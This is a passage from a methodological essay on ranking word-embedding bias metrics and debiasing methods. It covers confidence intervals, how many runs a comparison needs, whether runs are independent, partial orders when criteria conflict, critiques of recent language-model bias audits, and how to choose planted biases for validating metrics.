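| 10 | 0.012 ± 2.26 × 0.03 / √10 | −0.009 to 0.033 |
| 40 | 0.012 ± 2.02 × 0.03 / √40 | 0.002 to 0.022 |

With ten runs, the interval includes zero, so either method could be better and the data don't support a ranking. With forty runs and the same average and spread, A ranks above B on this metric. The lower end of the interval is only 0.002, though, so the advantage may be too small to matter.

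If the true difference were exactly 0.012, about three in ten experiments with forty runs would still produce an interval that includes zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero would require about 52 runs. The experimenter also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the interval excludes zero makes a false ranking more likely.

Testing both methods on the same embeddings can reduce the number of runs needed, to about a tenth if the two methods' scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9 across embeddings. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, recommend this design for language models. They trained BERT 25 times with different seeds, because a result from one trained model may not apply to the training procedure in general. To calculate intervals, they repeatedly resample both the trained models and the test examples. For word embeddings,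 the equivalent is to resample training runs and target words. An interval based on training runs alone doesn't account for how the result might change with other target words, such as different occupations.

The runs must also be independent. Hai and Li tested a procedure that split one dataset in five different ways and treated the results as five separate experiments. On random vectors with no bias, it produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, an average of 1.4 pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. A stricter threshold for each pair can correct for this.

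Variation between runs doesn't always mean the metric is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a measurement may change because the thing being measured has changed, as when adults get shorter with age. Similarly, two embeddings trained with different seeds may really differ in bias. Planted biases help distinguish such differences from measurement error, because the experimenter knows how much of the bias should have stayed the same.

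### When to leave methods unranked

Suppose we add a third hypothetical method, R, to the comparison of P and Q. Suppose also that all three are useful enough and that the differences below are well outside the margin of error. Lower is better on both scores.

| Method | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Q | 0 | 0.018 |
| R | 0.16 | 0.020 |

P and Q beat R on both scores, but Q beats P on skew and P beats Q on the other score. If both kinds of bias matter, the result is a partial order in which P and Q rank above R, with no order between them. If the intended program only compares occupations with each other, skew is irrelevant and P ranks first.

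*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which concerns the algorithms that train models, argues for partial rankings when criteria conflict, because forcing everything into a single list hides that some pairs are not comparable. The paper also cites a proof that no procedure can combine several complete rankings into one while meeting certain natural conditions. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) develops a less strict rule, under which one classifier beats another if it has the higher expected value under every scoring rule that fits the available information. That information can include how large some differences are as well as their order.

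Unlike average ranks, a partial order doesn't change when the same metric is counted twice, and adding another method can't reverse the order of P and Q. But it may rank few pairs of methods. If k metrics were unrelated, the chance that they would all put two equally good methods in the same order would be 2/2ᵏ, which is 50% for two metrics and about 6% for five. The comparison should therefore include only metrics that matter for the stated use.

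Uncertainty makes the rule even stricter, because a method might be much better on one metric and about equal on another. A reasonable compromise is to rank method A above method B if A is clearly better on at least one metric and the uncertainty intervals rule out A being worse than B by more than a small, preset margin on any other.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of language models often omit several of these steps. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) trained each model once with each method and marked the best and second-best scores in their tables, without intervals. On the sentence version of WEAT, their method scored 0.25 for gender bias in BERT and the runner-up scored 0.27. With one run each, we can't tell whether another random seed would change that order.

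Yadav (2026) took more care in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, an audit of embedding models for recruitment presented at a workshop that autumn. The audit examined six models that turn a whole text into one vector. One test used 99,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. It measured how similar men's and women's biographies were within each profession and counted higher similarity as less bias.

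Yadav's first analysis treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, up to 290 million pairs in one profession. A difference of just 0.0046 between two models then gave a p-value of practically zero. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the pairs were not independent. The corrected analysis gave each model one score per profession and compared the 28 scores in pairs:

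| Further training of the same E5 model | Change in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge distillation (imitating another model's output) | −0.177 | −0.187 to −0.167 |
| Binary classification (telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones) | −0.012 | −0.028 to 0.002 |

Similarity between men's and women's biographies fell in all 28 professions after distillation, but the difference became unstable and sometimes changed direction when Yadav centred the vectors on zero or removed their main components. Distillation may have spread all the biographies further apart. Comparing the similarity between men and women with the similarity among men would help to check this. The narrow interval accounts for variation between professions, but it can't correct for a measure that responds to something other than gender.

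Yadav compares a distilled model with a classification model using StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. For professions, the distilled model scored 0.0129 and the classification model −0.0002, which fits the claim that distillation increases bias. For gender, the distilled model scored 0.0132 and the classification model 0.0142. Only the distilled model's gender score differed significantly from zero, even though the classification model's was higher. To rank the two models, a significance test would have to compare their scores with each other rather than with zero.

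The audit follows several of the steps above, and Yadav warns against treating a non-significant result as proof that there is no bias. The audit's intervals account for variation in the choice of professions but not for variation between training runs, and it did not measure how the models would rank real candidates.

### Cost and the choice of planted biases

Jacobs and Wallach concede that checking reliability and validity can be time-consuming. For large models, the computing required may be prohibitive. Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models each took about 1,728 hours on Google's specialised chips, for a total of about 43,200 hours. They released the models for other researchers to reuse.

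The same solution would suit static embeddings well, since they are much smaller. If one group published forty embeddings trained with different seeds, anyone could apply hard debiasing and similar methods to all of them. Testing applications would still take time. Katô and Miyao reported 1.25 hours per coreference model, so forty paired runs of two methods would take 100 hours on a graphics processor. Researchers can save some of this time by planting biases first, since that may rule out a metric before the long runs begin.

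The choice of planted biases is harder to settle, because it can favour a metric. In the table of detection limits, the skew score is best at detecting a shared lean, the WEAT difference is best at detecting a weak stereotype, and the largest single lean is best at detecting a bias in five words. A developer could make any of the three look best by planting only the kind of bias it detects best. Planting bias by adding a multiple of the he–she direction to the vectors would also favour metrics that measure along that direction.

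Planting the bias in the training text, as Schröder and colleagues did, is fairer because it doesn't determine where the bias will appear in the vectors. It also helps if someone other than the metric's developer chooses the biases and publishes them before scoring begins. Even then, sentences from a few templates may not reproduce the range of related words that surrounds "nurse" in ordinary text. Passing the test shows that a metric can detect the planted kinds of bias, but it could still miss others.
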